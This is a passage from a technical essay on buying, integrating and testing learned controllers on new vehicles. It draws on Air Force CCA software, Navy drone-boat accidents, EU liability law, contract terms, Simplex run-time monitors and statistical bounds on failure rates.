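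The flights of February 2026 were weaker proof than that. Sidekick flew on one aircraft and Hivemind on the other, so the flights showed only that those two pairings worked. To show that the software is replaceable, the Air Force would have to fly both programs on one aircraft, or one program on both. Hivemind had already flown on a General Atomics drone, a Navy target drone and the H145 helicopter, which suggests that it can move between machines. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Hivemind has since flown several CCAs together. If both CCA designs took part, that would show the software is replaceable, but UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI did not specify which models flew.

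It isn't clear how long a swap takes. Collins called its integration "rapid" without giving a time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Anduril said it had worked closely with Shield AI for several months before their first flight.

The Air Force has bought the aircraft quickly so far, awarding the contracts four months ahead of schedule and about two years after the prototype awards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that Helfrich told reporters the aircraft were meeting or beating a target of a third of an F-35's cost, or roughly $30 million each. Neither airframe had to wait for the mission software, but the Air Force has ordered production aircraft about a year before it expects to choose the main software supplier. If the chosen software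 needs a faster computer or another sensor, somebody will have to refit the aircraft already built.

Competition also makes the relationship between the suppliers awkward. Anduril makes the production aircraft, the FQ-44, and has helped Shield AI fit Hivemind to it. Anduril is also competing against Shield AI to become the main supplier of mission software. There is no sign that Anduril has failed to cooperate, but a firm in that position gains little from solving a rival's problems quickly, and it may learn a lot about how the rival's software works. A buyer with such suppliers needs its own engineers present when they work together.

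A port authority has nothing like the Air Force's engineering staff. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight, and *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) lists six military organisations that worked on the demonstration, including a test wing, a software engineering group and a branch that deals only with CCA autonomy.

The GAO assessment of July 2026 does not review CCA individually, so it provides no independent audit of how the Air Force is handling the work. Its general findings give some cause for concern. Most of the programmes that GAO surveyed were using modular interfaces or planned to, but few had tested a physical prototype of the whole system in operational conditions while linking it to a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep up to date with data from the real machine.

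Owning the interface is probably worth the burden for a buyer with a large fleet, several types of host and a permanent test organisation. A port that wants twenty identical trucks has much less to gain. It would usually do better with a prime contractor and a clause giving it the right to the interface document, in case the contractor fails or raises its prices.

### The Navy's drone boats

US Navy tests in 2025 show how buying the controller and the host separately can go wrong. The Navy was testing small uncrewed boats for Replicator, a $1 billion programme meant to field thousands of air and sea drones quickly. BlackSea Technologies built one of the boats, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and L3Harris and Anduril each supplied software to run it.

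On 20 August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents. In one, during a July test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat ran into its side, rode over its deck and fell back into the water. The boats came from two competitors, BlackSea and Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat, from its appearance in the video, as probably Saronic's and the moving one as probably a BlackSea GARC.

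The earlier accident, on 23 June, nearly killed someone. A support boat was towing a GARC when the GARC suddenly accelerated and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The boats were supposed to leave harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. But an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released a safety lock, and the GARC, which was running L3Harris's software, switched to autonomous mode.

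In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to a towboat. Unless the tow rope was longer than 80 metres, the boat could not keep that distance, and it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat. The captain had no way to take control of the boat. After he fell in, the GARC turned and came towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and the captain of another towboat put his own vessel between them. A third boat picked him up. The episode lasted about three minutes.

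The accounts differ in places. The Maritime Executive reports that the accidental command turned the engine on and that the GARC hit the support boat. Both it and Manson say that a person sent a command by mistake, but Reuters does not mention one. The message that released the lock was evidently valid, and the boat obeyed it, so a better message format would not have helped. There was no check on whether the boat was under tow.

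A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Nothing indicates that the software was learned, and a fixed distance of 80 metres sounds like a rule an engineer wrote.

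After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two of Reuters' sources. The Pentagon did not explain why, so the pause doesn't establish that L3Harris was at fault. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomy products, said L3Harris stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its software. The company later told Manson that the operator on the dock wasn't one of its employees.

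The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea for boats, while the Defense Innovation Unit held the L3Harris contract. A buyer that uses separate contracts is the integrator by default, but here the buyer was two government offices. The Navy had also dismissed the head of its own drone boat office, and by August, a few months later, that office was under review.

Manson reports that the boats were afterwards given a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that the rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. An integrator could have asked for all of these inexpensive measures before the first tow. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, far fewer than planned.

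### Who is responsible under EU law

A buyer in the European Union can't settle everything by contract, because two EU laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, assign some duties directly. The AI Act excludes military systems and the Machinery Regulation excludes machinery built for military use, so the port truck is a better example here than the Air Force's aircraft or the Navy's boats.

The AI Act of 2024 puts most duties for a high-risk AI system on its "provider", which must manage the risks, keep the technical documentation and have the system assessed. When a manufacturer sells a product under its own name with a high-risk learned safety component inside, Article 25 generally makes that manufacturer the provider, even if a specialist trained the component. The specialist must agree in writing what information and technical access it will supply. A firm that later substantially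 modifies the system becomes the provider. A port that retrained its trucks' controller could take on the original provider's duties, unless the original assessment had allowed for the change.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Negotiators also discussed removing machinery from the Act's direct scope, so a truck builder should check the amended text before assuming that both laws apply.

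The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, holds the manufacturer responsible for the safety of the complete machine. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine for their own use, so a port that buys trucks and controllers separately and joins them could count as one. Someone who substantially modifies a machine can also become its manufacturer.

The Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That wording fits a system that keeps learning during use better than it fits a network whose weights stay fixed after delivery. Before signing, the buyer of a fixed network should ask the manufacturer which assessment it intends to follow and why.

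Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, and the AI Act affects them mainly through future rules made under those laws.

### Terms for a combined system

Whichever structure a buyer chooses, the contracts should name the integrator and a person within it who has the authority to stop a test. That person should be able to do so without asking either supplier, and the buyer should not owe a penalty for the lost day. If two offices of the buyer hold the contracts, as with the drone boats, both must accept that person's decision.

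The interface document should give physical ranges as well as message formats. For the port truck, it might give a brake response time of at most 0.6 seconds and a deceleration of at least 3.5 metres per second squared at full load. These ranges determine who pays for any retraining. The real truck, at 0.5 seconds and 4 metres per second squared, is within them, so the controller supplier should have trained for it and pays. If the delay had been 0.8 seconds, the truck builder would pay.

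Wide ranges protect the truck builder and give the buyer a clear rule, but they make the truck slightly slower. A controller that always assumes the worst permitted brakes will allow 20.3 metres to stop from 10 metres a second, when the real truck needs 17.5. The parties can narrow the ranges once engineers have measured the finished truck.

Payments should depend on tests of the connection, because a supplier that has already received most of its money for delivering a part has little reason to help the other one. A possible schedule for the truck would be:

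| Event | Truck builder receives | Controller supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the part by itself | 30% | 10% |
| Exchange of messages with the real brake computer, including late and corrupted ones | 10% | 20% |
| Measurement of the brakes, empty and loaded | 30% | – |
| Success in a simulator corrected with those measurements | – | 30% |
| Success together on a closed track | 20% | 25% |
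| Three months of satisfactory work at the port | 10% | 15% |

Suppliers can fairly object to this, because a small software firm may run out of money while it waits for someone else's truck. To reduce that risk, the contract can release a payment if the other supplier caused the failure, though that again requires evidence of who caused it.

The buyer needs rights to the separate logs of commands and responses, kept on a common clock, and permission to show them to both suppliers. Without that permission, the truck builder may have to diagnose a braking fault without knowing what commands the controller sent. The buyer also needs copies of the test builds (the software versions the supplier used in trials) so that it can repeat an old test after a fault appears.

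The supplier should have to give advance notice of retraining, because new weights can change the controller's behaviour in any situation, including ones the supplier did not mean to alter. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Requiring a month's notice would make that impossible and delay urgent safety fixes. A better clause would allow a quick release if the new version has passed an agreed set of simulated tests, but limit the machine to low speeds and light loads until the joint tests are complete. The host builder should also have to give notice of changes, because brake valves from a new supplier can invalidate the controller's training even if the software stays the same.

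The contracts should also provide for either the truck or the controller being late. If the controller isn't ready, the port needs the right to postpone truck deliveries at a price agreed beforehand, or to run the trucks with a simpler controller or a remote driver. If the truck is late, the controller supplier needs more time. A grounding as long as the YFQ-42A's would take up nearly a quarter of a six-month software contract, and a supplier with no other aircraft to test on would lose that time. After a fixed date, the buyer should be able to leave either contract and take the interface document, the logs and the latest test build to a replacement supplier.

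## Limiting what the controller can do

The usual precaution against a learned controller's mistakes, such as braking too late, is to add a simpler controller that can take over in time. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. Its developers wanted a safe way to try out new controllers and update the software of running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to learned components.

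### How Simplex works

The learned controller operates the vehicle almost all the time. A run-time monitor checks its commands, and a fallback controller is ready to replace it. One cycle, which might take a tenth of a second, goes like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle by the next cycle.
3. The monitor predicts whether the fallback controller, starting from there, could still keep the vehicle safe.
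4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the fallback controller takes over.
5. Once the danger has passed, the monitor may give control back.

If the learned controller regains control immediately, it and the fallback may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in control until the vehicle meets a set condition, such as a complete stop.

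Astrobee's software switched controllers only after the position error grew too large. That was good enough for a slow robot that could hold still, but a fast vehicle needs the prediction in step 3.

The same method works when the unreliable controller is a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the method saved an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

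Because the monitor checks only the result a command would have, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again whenever the supplier retrains the network. That would make the overnight updates that Shield AI expects much easier to accept. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### The recoverable set

A vehicle may have hit nothing yet and still be certain to crash. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in that position. The recoverable set contains only those states, meaning combinations of position, speed and so on, from which the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, a state is in the set if the distance $d$ to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, which has the same formula as the port truck's:

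$$d \ge v\,t_h + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $t_h$ is the time between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, and $a$ is the deceleration that the fallback can achieve.

Few machines have such a short formula. An aircraft's monitor might instead simulate the whole recovery on board and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a level circle at a safe height. Longer predictions are less reliable because small errors in the starting state or the model have more time to grow.

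The monitor must also allow for movement between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest the state can change and the time between checks. At 15 metres a second and ten checks a second, the margin is 1.5 metres.

### When the model of the host is wrong

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex to deal with the risks that remain after design and testing, including those from incomplete models. This is only partly right for a new host, because its monitor and fallback controller depend on a model of the host, as the learned controller does, and the engineers may well base all three on the same drawings. Hobbs and colleagues say that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly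 from the model it was based on.

Suppose that a new driverless van is travelling at 15 metres a second. Its designers expect it to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the handover takes 0.3 seconds. It should therefore need

$$15 \times 0.3 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so the monitor lets the learned controller continue until the van is 23.25 metres from an obstacle. But the real brakes manage only 4.5 metres per second squared, and the van needs 4.5 + 25 = 29.5 metres. The monitor acts 6.25 metres too late, and the van hits the obstacle at 27 kilometres an hour.

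As with the port truck, no part has malfunctioned. But this time the wrong brake figure has also made the monitor and the fallback ineffective, which were meant to catch the learned controller's mistakes.

A shared error of this kind also invalidates the calculation that makes a backup attractive. If the learned controller fails on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail on one in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both fail on one approach in a million. If a wrong brake figure causes both failures, both could fail on as many as one approach in 1,000.

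*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another version of Simplex, which checks plans during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance. In one case study, it kept groups of simulated F-16s under neural network control from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Not needing a proven fallback could help in a new host, but the method relies on a model of the vehicle as heavily as versions with a proven fallback do, because checking a plan means predicting what the aircraft will do.

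### What a safety margin costs

The simplest fix is to use the lowest plausible braking rate in the monitor's formula. If the team knows only that the van brakes at between 4.5 and 6 metres per second squared, the monitor should use 4.5 and act at 29.5 metres.

The drawback is that some takeovers are needless. In a hypothetical set of 100 approaches at 15 metres a second, the learned controller starts full braking at distances spread evenly between 25 and 35 metres, and the brakes take the same 0.3 seconds to respond. The table counts only takeovers that come before the learned controller has started to brake.

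| Braking the monitor assumes | Distance at which it acts | Needless takeovers if real braking is 6 m/s² | Collisions if real braking is 4.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 23.25 m | 0 | 45 |
| 4.5 m/s² | 29.5 m | 45 | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | 32.6 m | 76 | 0 |

Forty-five needless emergency stops are much better than 45 collisions, but people may not tolerate them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers then treated an automatic pull-up as acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

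Measuring the host vehicle's braking is a better way to reduce needless takeovers than accepting more risk. If tests showed that the van always decelerates by at least 5.4 metres per second squared when braking, the monitor could act at 25.3 metres and would make only about 3 needless takeovers in 100. The team could also vary the limit with the load, since an empty van may stop sooner than a full one. But the monitor would then depend on a weight figure, and the YFQ-42A crashed after its autopilot got the aircraft's weight wrong.

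### Synergistic Simplex

Simple monitors also brake needlessly because they have less information than the learned system. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *Synergistic Simplex* by letting the monitor use some of the learned system's results.

One approach starts from Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars whose learned software may miss an obstacle. In this design, a conventional program looks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. The program is sure to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the car's path.

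The new design adds two links between the learned software and the monitor. The first sends the monitor the lane boundaries that the software has found. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. If the software proposes an unsafe plan, the monitor uses the second link to report which limits the plan broke, and the software proposes another. The car brakes only if the new plan is unsafe too.

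Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from using unverified output. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can safely use such output if the output is independent of the function the monitor guards, which in their design is obstacle detection. Lane detection qualifies because neither function uses the other's results. The monitor may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then make both miss the same obstacle. It also may not use results computed from the detector's output, because that would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

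The guarantee covers a missed obstacle only if the obstacle is stationary or moving away, the lane boundaries are correct, and the sensors and brakes work. The paper likens assuming correct lane boundaries to assuming working brakes, which any such design must do. But in a new vehicle or machine, the brakes are also in doubt.

The new design is less safe than its predecessor if the software gets the lanes wrong and misses the obstacle at the same time. Let $f_1$ be the chance that the lane error alone makes the car drive unsafely, $f_2$ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor. The chance of unsafe driving is then

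$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no monitor:}\quad & f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2\\
\text{Perception Simplex:}\quad & f_1\\
\text{Synergistic Simplex:}\quad & f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3
\end{aligned}$$

With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, the results are 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. The paper calls the extra risk marginal, which is true only if double faults are rare or $f_3$ is small. Double faults may not be rare, because the functions are "independent" only in the sense that neither feeds the other. In the experiments, both outputs came from one network using the same camera and lidar, so a camera mounted at a slightly different angle than in training could degrade both.

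The main experiments used a learned driving system called TransFuser++ in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, to imitate a system that had not seen the obstacle. They tested three set-ups in two situations, with ten runs of each combination, or 60 runs in all.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
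|---|---|---|
| **Learned system alone** | Collided in every run | Finished 10 of 10 runs, in 10.5 s on average |
| **Perception Simplex** | No collisions, finished no runs | No collisions, finished 1 of 10, in 15.3 s |
| **Synergistic Simplex (lane link only)** | No collisions, finished no runs | No collisions, finished 7 of 10, in 15.1 s on average |

A run ended whenever emergency braking stopped the car, so neither protected version finished any run that had an obstacle in the car's lane. TransFuser++ can't accept external limits, so the researchers tested the return link separately, on a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. There the car finished 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the monitor had to brake.

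Finishing seven of ten runs rather than one of ten is a clear improvement, even with so few runs. But nobody has tested the two links together, and all the CARLA runs were in clear daylight without other traffic. A buyer also can't tell from these runs how a car would behave if its real brakes were weaker than the monitor assumes.

### What the aviation standard requires

Run-time assurance is the general name for Simplex and similar methods. The standards body ASTM International covers it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The standard allows an aircraft to use a function that has not been through normal aviation software checks, as long as trustworthy components keep its behaviour within limits.

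The designer has to work out where that protection exists. In the standard's notation,

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{RF}} \cap D_{\text{M}}$$

where $D_{\text{RF}}$ contains the operating points at which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{\text{M}}$ those at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour. The system may be in use only where the two overlap. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who worked on the revision, say that designers must close any gap with another monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there. They also say the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they guard. A safety-critical controller therefore needs a monitor and a fallback built to the strictest level.

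The standard also requires the designer to measure and allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Switching must not cause a harmful jolt, and the system must detect and handle failures of its own monitor and fallback. The standard recommends, but does not require, safety margins, an acceptable false-alarm rate, and not using a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

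Integrating hardware and software is outside the ASTM standard's scope. A designer could therefore follow the coverage process carefully but use the wrong mass or braking figure, and end up with an approved area that is too large. Incoming data could also be wrong without failing its checks, which would reject a compass reading of 400 degrees but might accept a lane boundary one metre out of place.

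### Choices for the engineer

The monitor can have its own sensors, so that one broken sensor doesn't give false readings to both it and the learned controller. Separate sensors add expense and weight, and the system needs a rule for when they disagree with the controller's. They also don't correct a wrong model. Even with a second, perfect speed sensor, the van's monitor would still calculate 23.25 metres. It would be more useful to add a check that compares the van's actual deceleration with the assumed figure each time it brakes hard.

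The fallback controller should have a track record on the same vehicle or machine before the learned controller takes over. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Those laws were proven on the 747 but still needed testing on the 777. Tests of a fallback should also start from the difficult states in which it will take over, such as halfway round a bend with a full load, because gentle driving along a normal route doesn't show that it can handle them.

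Engineers can also limit the strength of the learned controller's commands and how fast they change. Limiting steering speed gives the monitor more time, but it also slows any swerve to avoid somebody. Limits on the vehicle itself need similar care. If the van's speed is limited to 13 metres a second, its real stopping distance falls to 22.7 metres, so a monitor that still acted at 23.25 metres would be in time. But if the monitor recalculates for the lower speed with the wrong brake figure, it will act at 18 metres, which is again too late.

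A filter can alter each command just enough to keep the machine safe, as the one on the X-62A did. This is smoother than switching controllers, but it takes more computing and still needs an accurate model.

ASTM also allows a human to be the fallback, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft on which a safety pilot could take over from a controller containing a neural network. Suppose an attentive operator of the van needs 2 seconds to notice a warning and start braking. The van travels 30 metres in that time and another 25 while braking, so the warning has to come 55 metres from the obstacle. The learned controller normally starts braking at 25 to 35 metres, so the operator would get a warning on every approach and would soon learn to ignore it. A person is a reasonable fallback for problems that develop slowly, such as a gradual drift off course at a safe height,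 but the fallback for a collision two seconds away has to be automatic.

### When no fallback is safe

Simplex works only if the machine has a safe state it can switch to. A van can stop, an aeroplane at height can circle, and the InnoCube satellite could tumble. Even on the ground, stopping can be unsafe, for instance on a railway crossing.

During take-off, an aircraft can reach a point where it no longer has room to stop. At 70 metres a second with 600 metres of runway left, an aircraft braking at 3 metres per second squared would need more than 800 metres. It has to keep accelerating and fly, so a fallback that can only brake is useless. The fallback must be able to complete the take-off, which means building and proving a second flight controller. If an engine has also failed, the aircraft may have no safe option even with that fallback.

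A normal landing looks like an approaching crash to a ground-collision monitor, so Auto GCAS doesn't act during landings. It also doesn't act when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or during aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a separate check that prevents sudden recovery manoeuvres while a machine is physically attached to another. A drone boat that will be towed should have this check too.

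In phases like these, a team can use a conventional controller and let the learned one take over only at heights where recovery is possible. A longer runway or a lighter load can also shorten the period when recovery is impossible. If only the learned controller can fly the aircraft through that period, a monitor can't protect anyone during it, and the case for taking off has to rest on evidence about the controller collected beforehand.

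## Testing the combined system

With or without a fallback, a team needs evidence of how this particular controller performs on this particular machine, and it has to collect most of that evidence before the machine works near people. The safest order is to start with tests in which a failure does no harm and move to the next stage only when the results are good enough.

### The test sequence

The table applies this order to the port truck and its learned braking controller. The figures are examples, and a real team would choose its own before the first run.

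| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with varied brakes, loads and road surfaces | The simulator includes every quantity in the interface document | The truck hits anything while its brakes are within the agreed ranges |
| Hardware-in-the-loop, with real brake parts and a simulated truck | The same version of the controller has passed the simulated runs | A command arrives late, or the brakes respond outside the agreed ranges |
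| Supervised driving on a closed track, at up to 2 metres a second | The remote stop and the fallback controller work on the real truck | The supervisor has to step in, or a stop is 10% longer than predicted |
| Gradual widening to 10 metres a second, full loads and wet roads | The team has explained every anomaly so far | Any earlier stop condition recurs, or the monitor takes over more often than at the previous step |

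In the simulation stage, testers vary the truck itself as well as the traffic. If a collision happens only with slow valves, weak brakes and a heavy load, each in the worst tenth of its range, only about one random run in 1,000 will combine them. Testers should therefore also set up some runs with such combinations deliberately.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real parts to a simulated vehicle. The truck's controller runs on the computer it will use in service and opens real valves on a bench, while a simulator calculates how the truck would slow down. This would reveal the mismatch in the valves' delay before anyone drove the truck. It also tests the computer, which matters because engineers usually train a network on powerful machines and install it on a smaller one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this can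 introduce subtle discrepancies. One check is to give both computers the same recorded inputs and compare the commands they produce.

The third stage limits the damage a mistake can do. A team can tether a drone, raise a truck's drive wheels off the ground, or drive slowly on an empty track with someone ready to stop the machine.

During the last stage, the team should change one thing at a time and raise the speed in smaller steps as it gets higher, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Going from 2 to 4 metres a second adds 1.5 metres to the loaded truck's braking distance, and going from 8 to 10 adds 4.5 metres.

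Stop conditions should cover unexpected results as well as accidents. Suppose the loaded truck should stop in 7.5 metres from 6 metres a second, but takes 8.4. Nobody is hurt, but the team has misunderstood something about the brakes and shouldn't try 8 metres a second until it knows what. Writing the condition down beforehand helps, because a team that is already a month late can easily explain away one long stop.

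### A test with the collision protection off

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel struck a 27-foot rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water moments before the impact, and the boat was a total loss. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the operators to disable the vessel's anti-collision system. A reduced crew was watching from a separate boat just north of the collision.

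The US Coast Guard identified five factors that contributed to the collision, at least one of which concerned the test itself. Professional Mariner's account does not indicate that the vessel's software was learned, so the collision is evidence about how people arrange tests of any kind of controller.

A machine under test differs from the system its designers analysed. In Baltimore, the vessel's anti-collision system was disabled and its supervisors were on another boat, so avoiding other traffic presumably depended on them. They had to see a low rowing boat, realise that the vessel wouldn't avoid it, and stop the vessel in time. If that took ten seconds and the vessel was moving at 5 metres a second, it would travel 50 metres. Rowers usually sit facing backwards, so they may have been poorly placed to help avoid a collision.

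The test set-up therefore needs its own STPA, with the disabled protection removed from the diagram and the observers added. For each hazard the protection used to prevent, the team should name what now prevents it. In Uber's tests, the only replacement for the Volvo's emergency braking was a distracted operator.

Often the team can leave the anti-collision system on. It could put a simulated obstacle into the controller's data instead of using a real one, or program the anti-collision system to ignore only one marked buoy. If neither works, the team should run the test on closed water, with a dedicated lookout who has a stop button.

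### What failure-free operation shows

Once supervised operation begins, the team starts to collect hours or runs without a failure. Let $p$ be the chance of failure in one run, and assume that it stays the same and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

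By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the chance of failure per run. For continuous operation with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the bound is about $3/T$ per hour. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7. The true rate may be far below the bound, but showing that would take more testing.

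For a trained network, independence is the difficult assumption. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network with fixed weights always gives the same response to the same input, right or wrong. Its failure probability is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ responds wrongly to input $x$ and 0 if it responds correctly, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input occurs. All of the randomness comes from which inputs turn up. Three hundred laps of the same empty track are therefore closer to one trial than to 300.

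A single overall rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose 600 clean runs include only six on wet, windy nights. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5% overall, but 39% for those nights alone. If such nights make up a tenth of the truck's work, failures on them could affect almost 4% of all runs and still be consistent with the test results.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record of test results for each situation, such as each combination of rain, wind and time of day. They measure uncertainty as $W/(r+W)$, where $r$ is the number of observations and $W$ is usually 2 when the outcome is either success or failure. The uncertainty is 0.003 for all 600 runs together and 0.25 for the six. They tried the method on synthetic data and on a network that detects people and vehicles in road images, and report that it exposed weak spots and gaps in the data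 that a single rate hid. They haven't yet combined several components. An integrator could treat the host as another condition, alongside rain and wind. A new host would then start with no observations in any situation.

### Carrying hours over from an old host

A supplier will usually want credit for the old host's record. Take a controller that has run for 600 hours without a failure on an old host and 60 on the new one. If each old hour counts as a fraction $w$ of a new one, the bound is

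$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \le \frac{3}{60 + 600w}$$

| Weight $w$ | Hours that count | Bound on failures | What the weight assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% per hour | Nothing about how the two hosts compare |
| 0.2 | 180 | 1.7% per hour | The failure rate is at most five times as high on the new host |
| 1 | 660 | 0.45% per hour | The failure rate is no higher on the new host |

The last column follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the new host's failure rate is at most $k$ times the old one's, then $\lambda_{\text{old}} \ge \lambda_{\text{new}}/k$. The chance of a clean record on both is then

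$$e^{-600\lambda_{\text{old}} - 60\lambda_{\text{new}}} \le e^{-(600/k + 60)\lambda_{\text{new}}}$$

so an old hour is worth $1/k$ of a new one. An assessor who chooses 0.2 because it sounds moderate is in fact claiming that the new host is no more than five times as bad, and should have to defend that. Without any such limit the old hours add nothing, because the new host may have a fault of its own that no amount of driving elsewhere could reveal.

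Evidence for a limit would include identical controller weights on both hosts, similar responses from the hosts to identical commands, and old hours that cover the speeds and loads planned for the new machine. Minor events also help, because they happen more often than failures. If the monitor took over 12 times in the 600 old hours and three times in the 60 new ones, the rate is 2.5 times as high on the new machine. With so few events, though, the true ratio could be nearly 8. That would justify a weight of about 0.125 for the old hours and a bound of 2.2% per hour, provided that failures rise in the same proportion as takeovers. The overall confidence also falls to about 90%, because the calculation relies on two separate 95% bounds.

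Retraining can reset the weight to zero, for the 60 new hours as well as the 600 old ones, because it changes $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$, the list of inputs that the network gets wrong. A change of host doesn't change the network, but it changes how often each input occurs and sometimes which command is correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, approval also doesn't automatically carry over to a new computing platform, and the developer has to work out which evidence to collect again.

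Conservative Bayesian methods replace the weight with a limited statement of belief. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. In the conservative version, the assessor makes a single statement before the tests, such as being 80% confident that the new host's failure rate is at most 0.1% per hour. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. With $\theta$ for the assessor's confidence and $\varepsilon$ for the rate of 0.001, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than $b$ after $T$ clean hours is at least

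$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}$$

After 60 hours without a failure, an assessor who began 80% confident can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2.7% per hour. Starting at 90% lowers that bound to 1.3%. Starting at 50% raises it to 5.0%, the same as ignoring the old host. The assessor can base the 80% partly on the old host's record, but then can't also add that record's hours to $T$.

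All of these rates are high for a dangerous machine. Even 0.45% per hour allows one failure every 220 hours. Pai gives a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours for a "minor" aircraft failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload. Showing by operation alone that a system meets that limit would take 3,000 hours without a failure, on one version of the software.

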